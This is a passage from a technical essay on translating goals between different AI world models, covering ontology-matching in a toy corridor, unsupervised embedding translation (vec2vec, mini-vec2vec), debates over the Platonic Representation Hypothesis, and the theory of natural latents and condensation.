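A goal on the second cell translates less well. It becomes (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the middle cell is now worth about half as much as the target, which changes what the agent does. The agent cannot stand still in an inner cell, because its only actions are steps. In the old corridor, its best option was to go back and forth between cell 2 and either neighbour. In the new corridor, going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 earns an average of about 0.75 per step, while cells 1 and 2 earn 0.5, so the two neighbours are no longer equally good. This is a mistake if the programmer meant "one step from the left wall", but reasonable if she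 meant "the left half of the inside". The old model did not need to distinguish these meanings, and the new model contains no record of which one she intended.

### The mirror image

The goal "right end" carries over cleanly because the right end has its own sensor reading, while the inner cells share one. The search used no names for the cells, but it did use names for actions and readings. The sum compares "left" in one model with "left" in the other, and "right end" with "right end". In ontology matching, such shared symbols are called anchors. De Blanc treats them as fixed properties of the agent's body and does not consider models with different symbols, which is reasonable for an agent that only updates its beliefs.

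Suppose the new model comes from another robot, whose actions are x and y and whose readings are p, q and r. Action x means left, but someone who does not know this could read x as right and y as left, swap the readings for the two ends, and reverse the columns of φ, so that new cell 1 maps to old cell 4. This mirror-image map fits exactly as well as the correct one. Let J be the matrix that reverses the order of the five cells. Then JT₁(left)J = T₁(right), because reflection turns a step left into a step right. Replacing φ by φJ and φ⁻¹ by Jφ⁻¹ moves the entries of every product in the sum to mirrored positions without changing their values, so all the divergences stay the same. But the translated goal becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the agent walks to the left end.

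A better search would not help, because both maps are equally good, and neither would more experience of the same corridor. One anchor would settle the matter, such as the knowledge that x means left. So would an asymmetry in the world. If the left wall were sticky, so that a step away from it succeeded only half the time, and both models had learned this, the mirror-image map would make worse predictions and lose. Structure can replace labels only to the extent that the world is lopsided. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam's permutation argument extends the worry from mirror images to every reshuffling of what terms refer to.)

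The method also needs discrete states, since φ has a column for each one. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he left the cases of continuous models, replaced sensors and different time steps to others. For the continuous latent states of a neural network, φ has to be a fitted function, usually another network.

### Translating text embeddings without pairs

The nearest neural counterpart works on text embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, ideally so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. It doesn't predict a next state or take actions, so it is not a full world model, but translating between two embedding models raises the same question about labels. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, which learns such a translation without any passage that both models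 have embedded. It trains on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages, all from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers.

Let F translate from the first space to the second, and G from the second to the first. Both pass through a shared latent space. Training combines four losses.

1. Adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and F and G learn to fool it. Other discriminators do the same in the shared latent space.
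2. Reconstruction loss. An embedding that goes into the latent space and back into its own space should come out unchanged.
3. Cycle consistency. A round trip through the other model's space should also change little, so training reduces ‖G(F(u)) − u‖² + ‖F(G(v)) − v‖² for embeddings u of the first model and v of the second. De Blanc similarly observed that his φ⁻¹φ came close to leaving states unchanged.
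4. Vector space preservation. The dot products between pairs of translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the target space.

None of these losses uses the correct translation of any particular passage. The adversarial loss only makes the cloud of translated points resemble the target cloud, so a map that shuffled the points within the cloud would satisfy it equally well. If G undid the shuffle, cycle consistency would not penalize it either. But a shuffle usually puts unrelated passages side by side, which changes the dot products. In a test with the models GTE and GTR, removing either the fourth loss or cycle consistency cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero. Dhimoila and colleagues likewise found that matching overall distributions is not enough to align individual inputs.

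Jha and colleagues tested translations on batches of 8,192 new passages, checking whether the real embedding nearest to each translated one came from the same passage. They also recorded the rank of the correct embedding, which is 1 at best and averages about 4,096 for random guesses.

| Translation | Test passages | Correct matches | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Same source as training | 99% | 1.19 |
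| E5 to GTR | Same source as training | 82% | 2.56 |
| CLIP to Granite | Same source as training | 72% | 4.46 |
| GTE to CLIP | Same source as training | 0% | 3,233 |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 60% | 23 |
| E5 to GTR | Medical records | 1% | 1,030 |

The first two rows are impressive because these models were built from different language models and their raw embeddings have no visible similarity. Standard matching algorithms did not correctly match passages between such pairs, even when given embeddings of the same passages in both spaces. The results between GTE, E5 and Stella are less impressive because all three are built from the language model BERT and their embeddings mostly match without translation.

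The lower rows show cases where shared structure was not enough. CLIP learned partly from images, and translation to and from it was much worse, in some cases close to random. Medical records are very different from the Wikipedia material on which the translator trained. The amount of data matters too. With 50,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, the GTE-to-GTR translation still got 81% right, but with 10,000 it got 1%.

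Training was also unreliable. For unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs from different random starting values reached 80% correct matches within ten passes through the data, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues therefore kept the best of several runs, much as de Blanc did. But they defined success by the share of correct matches, which can't be computed without known pairs. Someone without pairs would have to judge the runs by their losses alone.

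### Matching clusters first

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a few simple steps. The method groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and computes how similar the cluster centres are to each other within each space. It then looks for the one-to-one pairing π of the clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best, by maximising

Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)),

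where Sᴬ(i, j) is the similarity of clusters i and j in space A.

An example with three clusters shows how similarities alone can match two spaces without labels. Suppose that in space A, clusters 1 and 2 have similarity 0.7, clusters 2 and 3 have 0.4, and clusters 1 and 3 have 0.2. In space B, clusters b and c have similarity 0.7, a and c have 0.4, and a and b have 0.2. Cluster 1 matches b because both have similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 to the other clusters in their space. In the same way, 2 matches c and 3 matches a. But if both 0.2s were 0.4s, clusters 1 and 2 would have the same similarities to the other clusters, and we couldn't tell which of them matches b and which matches c.

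Real clusters rarely tie exactly, but clustering is noisy, so the method repeats these steps 30 times and combines the results. It describes each embedding by its similarities to the matched centres and pairs it with the average of the 50 embeddings in the other space that have the most similar descriptions. It computes the best orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) from these rough pairs, then repeatedly applies the map, finds better pairs, and computes a new map.

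With the same five text models, Dar found correct matches for 96% to 100% of passages. A run used 60,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec had needed between one and seven days on GPUs. Runs on the pair GTR and GTE often settled on a worse solution until he raised the number of clusters to 30, and sometimes did so even then. The runs that settled on a worse solution still matched about 90% of passages correctly.

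These five models seem to arrange texts in almost the same shape, since a near-rotation suffices. The method depends on the two sets of passages covering the same topics in similar proportions. Both sets came from one collection, which serves a similar purpose to the shared sensor readings in the corridor. If one model's passages were all medical records and the other's all tweets, there might be no common clusters to find.

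### Whether models of one world resemble each other

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea that vec2vec rests on, which is that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from different kinds of input. The name alludes to Plato's cave. In the analogy, pictures and texts are shadows of one world, and models recover more of that world as they improve.

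They offered several reasons. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves less room for eccentric ones. For an idealised world, they gave a mathematical argument as well. Suppose that a model learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best solution gives observations a and b vectors f(a) and f(b) with

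f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, and no two events share either, then these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. A vision model and a language model then arrive at the same dot products, up to the constant. Subtracting the average vector from each set removes the constant, and two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection. That is the kind of map that Dar looks for.

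Real observations lose information, however. Captions usually leave out background details such as wallpaper, and a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues suggest that two models can therefore agree only as far as their inputs share information, and in their test longer and more detailed captions did improve agreement. They also report that they had not seen the same convergence in every field, giving the example of robotics, which had no standard way to represent the state of the world.

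Huh and colleagues' main measure compares neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score is the average fraction of those ten captions that belong to the ten pictures. It rose as the language models got better at predicting text, but reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 for two unrelated models. They left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference between the models.

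Critics have asked what the agreement consists of. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that there is no consensus on what representations supposedly converge to, and that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported agreement may reflect a growing number of random or spurious correlations.

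Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured how much similarity can arise by chance. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment, compares all pairwise similarities in two models at once. Its score is above zero even for unrelated random data and grows with the ratio of a layer's width to the number of samples. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favours deep models. Large models tend to be wide and deep, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations are not converging.

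To correct the score, one shuffles the pairs many times, so that each picture goes with some other picture's caption, and recomputes the score each time. Let s be the real score and t the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17. If the reported score is the highest over all layers, one also takes the highest over all layers in each shuffle.

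Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Some correlation remained, but they saw no systematic rise in the scores with model size. Another global measure, based on the best rotation between the two spaces, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They also found that models agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

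*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas the global measures use distances or other numerical similarities. The paper added the missing case, a global measure that ignores distances, using the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items with the smallest total length of links. With 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the same calibration, this score also rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs, it ranked the models almost exactly as the nearest-neighbour score did (a rank correlation of 0.968).

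They then made both scores sensitive to distance. A shared link between items i and j no longer counts as 1 but as

exp(−|log Dₓ(i, j) − log Dᵧ(i, j)| / τ),

where Dₓ and Dᵧ are the distances in the two models, scaled to be comparable. A small τ makes the test strict.

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Local score kept | Global score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
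| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is inevitable, because any mismatch counts for less as τ shrinks. The first two rows are close to what mismatches of around 10% would produce, so distances along shared links may differ only moderately. The rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, both locally and globally, and this is more informative than the drop itself. You and colleagues found the same pattern with video and text. As models improve, their representations therefore match more in which things are related, but much less clearly in how closely those things are related.

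This does not contradict the success of the translators. Dar's method needs models that agree at least roughly on distances, because a near-rotation preserves them. But he and Jha and colleagues mostly matched text models with text models, while the studies of convergence compared language with vision, which is harder. The poor results for CLIP are consistent with this. The distinction could matter for goals too, because "get within a certain distance of this state" requires more agreement between models than "stay in states like these", which requires only that they agree on neighbours.

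### Othello boards and simulated tasks

Board games are a cleaner test than pictures and captions because the world is small and its rules are known. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model to predict moves in Othello from the moves so far. The models never saw a board. If each had still learned to keep track of the board, we would expect their internal states to match.

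Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map between the final-layer activations of the two networks in each of seven pairs. One version of the map learned from paired activations, taken from the same moment in the same game. The other learned without paired activations by trying to fool a discriminator, as in vec2vec, and then went through rounds of refinement. The average cosine similarity after mapping was between 0.69 and 0.93 with paired activations, and between 0.73 and 0.97 without them. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the networks converge on similar representations of the game.

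These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because a high average cosine does not mean that the right items match. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, one standard matching method reached an average cosine of 0.85 between Granite and GTE without identifying any passages correctly. In the Othello results, the version without pairs scored higher than the version with pairs in five of fourteen comparisons. This is odd, since the pairs are extra information, but it is possibly because the algorithm, as printed, re-pairs each activation with its best match before computing the score. The Othello networks had also trained on only 20,000 games. Those trained on artificial games still made illegal moves in 27% to 38% of predictions, so it is unclear how much of the board they had learned to represent.

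Othello's starting position also stays the same if one flips the board along either long diagonal or turns it by 180 degrees. If the training games consist of random legal moves, every game is as likely as its flipped or turned version. One therefore cannot tell from such data whether a map preserves the board or flips it, and a goal such as "take the top left corner" could be mapped to the opposite corner. An investigator could rule this out by pairing activations from a single asymmetric position.

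*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on world models that respond to actions. In these systems, a fixed image encoder turns each camera frame into features, and a predictor learns to forecast the next features from the past ones and the agent's actions. Li, Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor with different encoders: SigLIP, MAE, ResNet and four sizes of DINOv2. The five simulated tasks included navigating a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope.

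They compared the predictors' internal states with the nearest-neighbour score, the measure that survives calibration. The predictors do not seem to have simply inherited their similarity from the encoders, which already resembled each other to some degree, because early in training the predictors were usually less alike than their encoders. By the tenth pass through the data they had often become more alike again, especially those built on transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE). Training to predict the same world seems to have brought them closer, although the similarity did not keep rising steadily with longer training.

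The ResNet predictor remained different from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, since ResNet is a convolutional network and the other encoders are transformers. But it was also the worst planner in four of the five tasks, so it may have differed because it had learned less about the world.

They then tested whether one model could use another's internal states. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained adapters to convert the features, and let the combined model plan. The planner chooses actions that bring the predicted features as close as possible to those of a goal image, so it depends on distances as well as neighbours. In the simpler maze task, the combinations succeeded in 72% to 90% of attempts. In the harder task, Wall, DINOv2 followed by SigLIP succeeded in 62% and the reverse order in 64%,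 compared with 90% and 86% for the two models on their own. When MAE supplied the first layers, success fell to 2% with DINOv2's last layers and to zero with SigLIP's.

Li and colleagues explain that an adapter can convert features but cannot add information the first model lacks, and MAE was the weaker planner in that task. The good combinations show that a fairly simple translation between two world models can exist, but not that anyone could find it from structure alone, because the adapters had to be trained.

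## The view that translation depends on conditions on the hidden variables

All the methods so far search for a translation and then test what they find. When a search fails, it is hard to tell whether the method was poor or the two models have no translation between them. Another approach is to ask under what conditions a translation must exist, whatever the other model's internal structure.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which latent variables, or hidden concepts, must be common to many minds. Two models can make the same predictions with very different internals, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Yet babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what a word could refer to before they hear it. Many minds therefore seem to share some hidden concepts.

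### Two agents with the same predictions

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as films of one room on Monday and on Friday. Each model also has a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, and the two can be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions.

1. Agreement on observables. Both models give every pair of values of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
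2. Mediation. In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Mediation means the latent accounts for everything the two observables have in common. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of rolls of a loaded die, the die's bias is a mediator, because it is the only reason the batches resemble each other.

Alice wants Λᴬ to be a function of Λᴮ, whichever mediator Bob uses. A function g with Λᴬ = g(Λᴮ) would be a translation map in the direction that de Blanc's formula requires. If U is Alice's goal stated in terms of her latent, then U∘g is the same goal stated in terms of Bob's.

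To get this guarantee, Alice also needs the latent to be redundant, meaning that each observable determines it without the other. For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch reveals it. To define approximate redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell use the conditional entropy H(Λ | X), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing X. It is zero if X determines Λ, and one bit if Λ is still as uncertain as a fair coin flip. A latent is approximately redundant if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small ε.

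They call a latent natural if it is both a mediator and redundant. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, two distant chunks are independent. Slow variables in a changing system are another example. If the furniture in a room moves every day but the walls don't, the positions of the walls should be roughly a natural latent between Monday's film and Friday's.

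### Why natural latents translate

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. The exact case with two observables has a short proof. Let R be redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and let M be any mediator. Given any value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given that value of M, which is possible only if R is constant there. R is therefore a function of M.

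The approximate version is

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_red is the redundancy error and ε_med is the mediation error, the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given M.

Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines hers. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same set of possibilities.

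The converse also holds: under these two assumptions, only natural latents have a guaranteed translation. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent. This is a strange model, but it meets the mediation condition because X₁ is trivially independent of X₂ once X₁ is given. For a translation to be guaranteed, Alice's latent must be a function of any latent Bob might use, so it must be a function of X₁. Bob may also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

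If Alice's latent is not natural, translation is not guaranteed, because some possible Bob has a latent that does not determine hers. The actual Bob may still have one that does. Neural networks trained in similar ways are presumably much more alike than two arbitrary mediators, so a translation can exist between them even without a guarantee. The successful Othello and embedding translations do not require natural latents.

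The two agents also have to meet different conditions. One reader, commenting on *Natural Latents*, pointed out that if a person's concept is redundant and an AI's latent is a mediator, the AI can gather information about X₁ and X₂ that the person never sees. The person can then, in principle, work out the value of the concept from the AI's latent alone.

The proof suggests a way to translate if Bob's model can generate observations. The method is to generate a possible X₁ from Bob's latent state and apply Alice's f₁ to it. In the exact case, every X₁ that Bob's model could generate from that state gives the same result. For a person and an AI, this means the person asks the AI for predicted footage and watches it. This is a real translation, but it covers only what the person could learn from watching such footage.

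### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same.

The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first median is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch nearly does. The two medians disagree for less than 2% of coins, and the uncertainty about the first median given the second batch is 0.058 bits on average. A rough hand calculation gives a similar figure. Only coins within about 0.03 of fair leave much uncertainty, and they make up about 6% of all coins and leave up to one bit each, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

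With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting each batch's redundancy error separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits, because only the second batch has any. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, and someone who knows the bias can guess the median correctly nearly 99% of the time.

These are averages over all coins, and most of the uncertainty comes from the nearly fair ones. If Alice and Bob both learn that the coin's bias is between 0.49 and 0.51, the remaining uncertainty rises above 0.9 bits, and the bias is almost useless for guessing the median. An exact translation would still hold whatever they learned of this kind, but an approximate one may fail in rare situations, and an agent pursuing a goal may well bring about situations that were rare before.

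The median is nearly redundant, but it is not a natural latent because it does not mediate between the batches. If one batch has 900 heads, we can expect about 900 in the next, but the median shows only that most flips were heads. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that. *$500 Bounty Problem* discusses a very similar case, the first binary digit of a coin's bias, which meets the redundancy conditions, but that does not make it natural.

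A finer concept, such as the bias rounded to one of ten values, would mediate better, leaving the batches to share only about one further bit. But more coins would lie near a boundary between two values, so the redundancy error would rise to about 0.3 bits. More flips do not remove this tradeoff, because larger batches can also distinguish finer differences in bias. Even the textbook example of a hidden parameter is therefore natural only in a fairly rough sense.

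### When no natural latent exists

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables satisfy a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. Many pairs of observables do not meet this condition.

Suppose two sensors on a vault door each report "open" half the time and agree 90% of the time, so all four combinations of reports occur. If f₁ of the first report always equals f₂ of the second, then f₁(open) must equal both f₂(open) and f₂(closed), and so must f₁(closed). This makes f₁ and f₂ the same constant. A constant cannot explain why the sensors usually agree, so they have no exact natural latent.

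Alice might believe that the first of two door sensors is always right and the second is wrong 10% of the time. Bob might believe the reverse. A third person might believe that each sensor is independently wrong 5.3% of the time. All three make identical predictions about the two sensors. But if we translate Alice's goal "keep the door closed" into Bob's model by using the same words, the two goals disagree on 10% of occasions, and more data from these sensors can't show who is right.

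More sensors would help. Suppose there are 20, each independently wrong 5.3% of the time, and let X₁ be the reports of ten of them and X₂ the reports of the other ten. Each group's reports now determine the state of the door to within a thousandth of a bit, and the two groups are independent given that state. Alice can no longer explain the data with a single infallible sensor, and any mediator that Bob uses must nearly determine whether the door is open.

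Observing a concept in many independent ways could therefore help it translate. But if all 20 sensors run through one cable and somebody tampers with it, both groups report "closed" while the door is open, because together they reveal the signal in the cable rather than the state of the door. People often care about things that no set of sensors nearly determines, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those.

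### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but most scenes contain many facts, each of which appears in some observations and not in others. Suppose cameras 1 and 2 face the vault door and camera 3 faces the yard. All three show whether it is day or night, but only the first two show whether the door is open. Each camera also records one detail that the others don't. The five facts are independent fair coin flips, so each carries one bit.

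There is no natural latent for all three cameras at once. The only fact that all three show is whether it is day or night, and that does not explain why cameras 1 and 2 show the door in the same state.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with such overlapping facts. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are spread over notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. For each visitor, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Ordinary compression makes the whole library as short as possible, but then the clerk may have to fetch all of it to answer even one question. Under condensation, a library does better when material that several questions need is in shared notebooks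 and the rest is in notebooks fetched only when needed.

In the probabilistic version, the questions are given variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latents. Y_S is the latent that contributes to the variables in the set S. One must be able to reconstruct each Xᵢ from the latents that contribute to it. For a set Q of questions, the conditioned score is

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T with T strictly larger than S and containing it),

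where the sum covers every S that overlaps Q. The entropies are conditional because the clerk always fetches the broader notebooks together with the narrower ones, so the narrower ones need not repeat their contents. The score can never be lower than H(X_Q), the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible Q.

| Question | Minimum, in bits | Each fact filed under the cameras that show it | One notebook per camera | Everything in one notebook |
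|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cameras 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| All three cameras | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Separate notebooks repeat the shared facts, and with a single notebook the clerk has to read about the door when someone asks about the yard. Only the first arrangement is perfect.

Perfect condensation is possible under conditions that resemble redundancy and mediation at every level. Each variable that a latent contributes to must be enough on its own to determine that latent. Given the broader latents that contain it, a latent must also be independent of all other latents except narrower ones.

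Some data do not allow this. In a hallway with a switch at each end, the lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. If both positions are random, then any two of the three facts (switch 1, switch 2, lamp) are independent, but any two determine the third. No pair has information in common to put in a shared notebook, so the library needs one bit for each fact, although the three together contain only two bits. Demski notes that some data of this kind do not have even an approximately perfect condensation.

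The version of the theory that uses strings instead of probabilities has another difficulty. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a long random string in which 70% of the digits are ones. Ideally, one notebook would record the 70% and each digit would have its own small notebook. For 1,000 digits, the best compression takes about 881 bits, but each notebook must hold at least one bit, so 1,000 notebooks need at least 1,000. The theory then favours either dropping the 70% or storing digits in groups, which means reading a whole group to look up a single digit.

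### What two condensations agree on

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same given variables correspond. For each set S, the latent Y_S and the latents for all larger sets containing S together determine their counterparts in the other condensation, and vice versa. He also proved an approximate version that allows for information leaking into neighbouring latents.

The agreement is between bundles of latents, not between single latents. In the camera example, Alice's notebook for cameras 1 and 2 records whether the door is open. Bob's might record whether the door is on schedule, meaning open by day and closed by night. Bob's arrangement is also perfect, since anyone who reads his notebook also reads the one about day and night and can work out whether the door is open. "Open" and "on schedule" do not determine each other on their own, but the pair (day or night, open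 or closed) determines the pair (day or night, on schedule or not), and vice versa.

A one-to-one correspondence between these two latents would therefore be wrong, and a complex correspondence is needed. The goal "keep the door closed" still translates into Bob's terms, as "on schedule at night, off schedule by day". But simply pairing latents with the same tags would produce an agent that opens the door every morning.

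Natural latents are a special case of this theory. Given a natural latent Λ, we can build a condensation by putting Λ in a notebook with all the tags and each Xᵢ in its own notebook. The score for Q is H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xᵢ | Λ) over Q. Mediation makes the second term nearly equal to H(X_Q | Λ), and redundancy makes H(Λ) + H(X_Q | Λ) nearly equal to H(X_Q). Each condition adds an error of at most ε, so the total error is at most 2ε.

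In the other direction, we can start from a good condensation and bundle together every latent that contributes to more than one variable. The bundle mediates between the variables, and we can still recover it if we leave out any one of them. In the camera example, the bundle contains whether it is day or night and the state of the door, and any two cameras reveal both. Camera 3 alone does not reveal both, so the bundle is natural only in a weaker sense. It meets the full definition when every latent in the bundle contributes to all the variables.

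Condensation could also explain when a learned model would have separate parts to match. Demski (2026) observes in *Condensation and Relevance* that a condensed representation lets people answer typical questions using small subsets of its information, and that such representations are sometimes called "symbolic". An ontology has this property because its curators wrote separate entries, whereas a neural network would have it only if training had somehow rewarded it.

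### Who divides the data

Both theories require the agents to agree on how to divide the data into X₁, X₂ and so on, and this division can determine which concept counts as natural.

The hallway lamp is the simplest example. If Alice puts the two switches in X₁ and the lamp in X₂, the natural latent is whether the lamp is on, because the switches and the lamp each determine it, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. If Bob puts switch 1 in X₁ and puts switch 2 and the lamp in X₂, the natural latent is the position of switch 1, by the same reasoning. Alice and Bob have the same data and make the same predictions, but their natural latents are statistically independent.

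This does not contradict the theorem, because Alice and Bob have different observables in its sense. But it does mean that assuming they agree on a division is a strong assumption. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" partly because dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. There is an obvious way to divide the footage from three cameras or two days. But a single picture can be divided into patches or colour channels, and a text into tokens or sentences, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one division over another.

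### From hidden variables to activations

A trained world model can come close to the mediation condition. Let X₁ be everything the system has observed so far and X₂ what it will observe next, leaving actions aside. The model computes its latent state z from X₁. If z predicts X₂ as well as X₁ would, then z mediates between them. The mediation error is the information X₁ carries about X₂ that z has lost. So if X₁ alone and X₂ alone would each reveal the layout of a room, a state that predicts well must also determine the layout. This applies to models that predict observations. MuZero is not trained to do so, and its state might lose the layout if the layout never affects the score.

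The theorem makes the layout a function of the whole vector z, but it does not show where in z the layout is, or whether it is a single direction or a dictionary entry. The function could also be very hard to compute, because entropy does not measure computational difficulty. A state that held the layout in encrypted form would still determine it. Demski raises the same objection to condensation, which counts the information retrieved but not the work needed to use it.

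Generating a predicted observation and reading the answer from it avoids this difficulty, because the model does its own decoding. But doing this for every state a planner considers can take a lot of computation, and some world models never generate observations.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to find natural latents directly from the joint distribution of the observables. It replaces each observable with a new random draw from its distribution given the others. The redraw loses details private to one observable, since the others contain no information about them, but it keeps whatever is redundant, so the redrawn values can serve as a candidate latent. This works for coins and dice, but for video the joint distribution is available in a usable form only as a trained model's approximation.

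Some theory does connect activations to hidden variables. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) supposes that a set of latent concepts z₁, …, z_ℓ generates both a context x and the next token. A language model turns the context into a vector f(x), and it has another vector for each possible next token. Under two conditions,

f(x) ≈ A · (log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x)) + b,

where A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector, and each log p(zᵢ | x) is a list of log-probabilities, one for each value that the concept can take. The first condition is that the vectors of the possible next tokens differ in enough independent directions. The second is that the context nearly determines the concepts, so that H(z | x) is close to zero.

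If two language models met these conditions for the same concepts, their vectors would be different linear mixtures of the same log-probabilities. A linear map would then translate the first model's vectors into the second's, as long as the first mixture lost no information. But the second condition is much like redundancy, and it is an assumption about the data that training does not enforce. For example, "She walked to the bank" leaves open whether there is a river. The linear maps in the SharedSAE experiments fell well short of a full translation, but they used an earlier layer than the one the theorem covers, so they do not test it directly.

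Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they also assume that both models make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which two trained networks never do. The networks will probably agree best on common situations and worst on unusual ones, where a mistranslated goal could do the most harm.

### Models with different inputs and outputs

Wentworth had earlier described the case of shared inputs and outputs as the easy version of the problem. If two agents have the same sensors and actions, one only needs to look for latent variables that play the same statistical role in both agents' models. In the general case, the agents observe different things, and a variable that is latent for one may be observable for the other.

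Suppose a kitchen has two robots, one with an infrared camera and one with an ordinary camera. The first reads a hotplate's temperature directly, while the second has to infer it from a red glow or steam. There is no common X to which both models assign probabilities, so the agreement condition cannot be stated. Different outputs cause a similar problem. If one robot has a gripper and the other has only wheels, "what happens if I close the gripper" has no direct counterpart in the second robot's model.

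Wentworth suggested that one has to locate the boundary of one model inside the other, or the boundaries of both inside a third. If the second robot's model includes the infrared camera as an object in the kitchen and predicts its readings, those readings are variables in both models, and the problem becomes easy again. Otherwise, translation needs an outside model that covers both robots' sensors. He found this unsatisfying because people pass concepts to each other without sharing a detailed underlying model of the physical world.

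The theorems don't require X₁ and X₂ to be raw sensor readings. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observables, and the given variables of a condensation can be things that an agent already believes in without observing them. Suppose we already know which variables stand for the contents of two pots in each robot's model. If both pots sit over lit burners on one gas supply, each pot reveals whether the gas has been cut off, and the state of the gas supply could be a natural latent between them. Its translation would then be guaranteed, provided that both models also agree on the probabilities for the pots and account for what the pots have in common. The theorem derives this third match from the two known ones, which serve as anchors in the ontology-matching sense and must be supplied separately.

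Translation is easier for an agent that improves its own world model while keeping its sensors and actions, as in de Blanc's corridor, than for a person who wants to give a goal to an AI, because the person and the AI seldom share sensors or actions.

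## The view that data and structure leave the interpretation open

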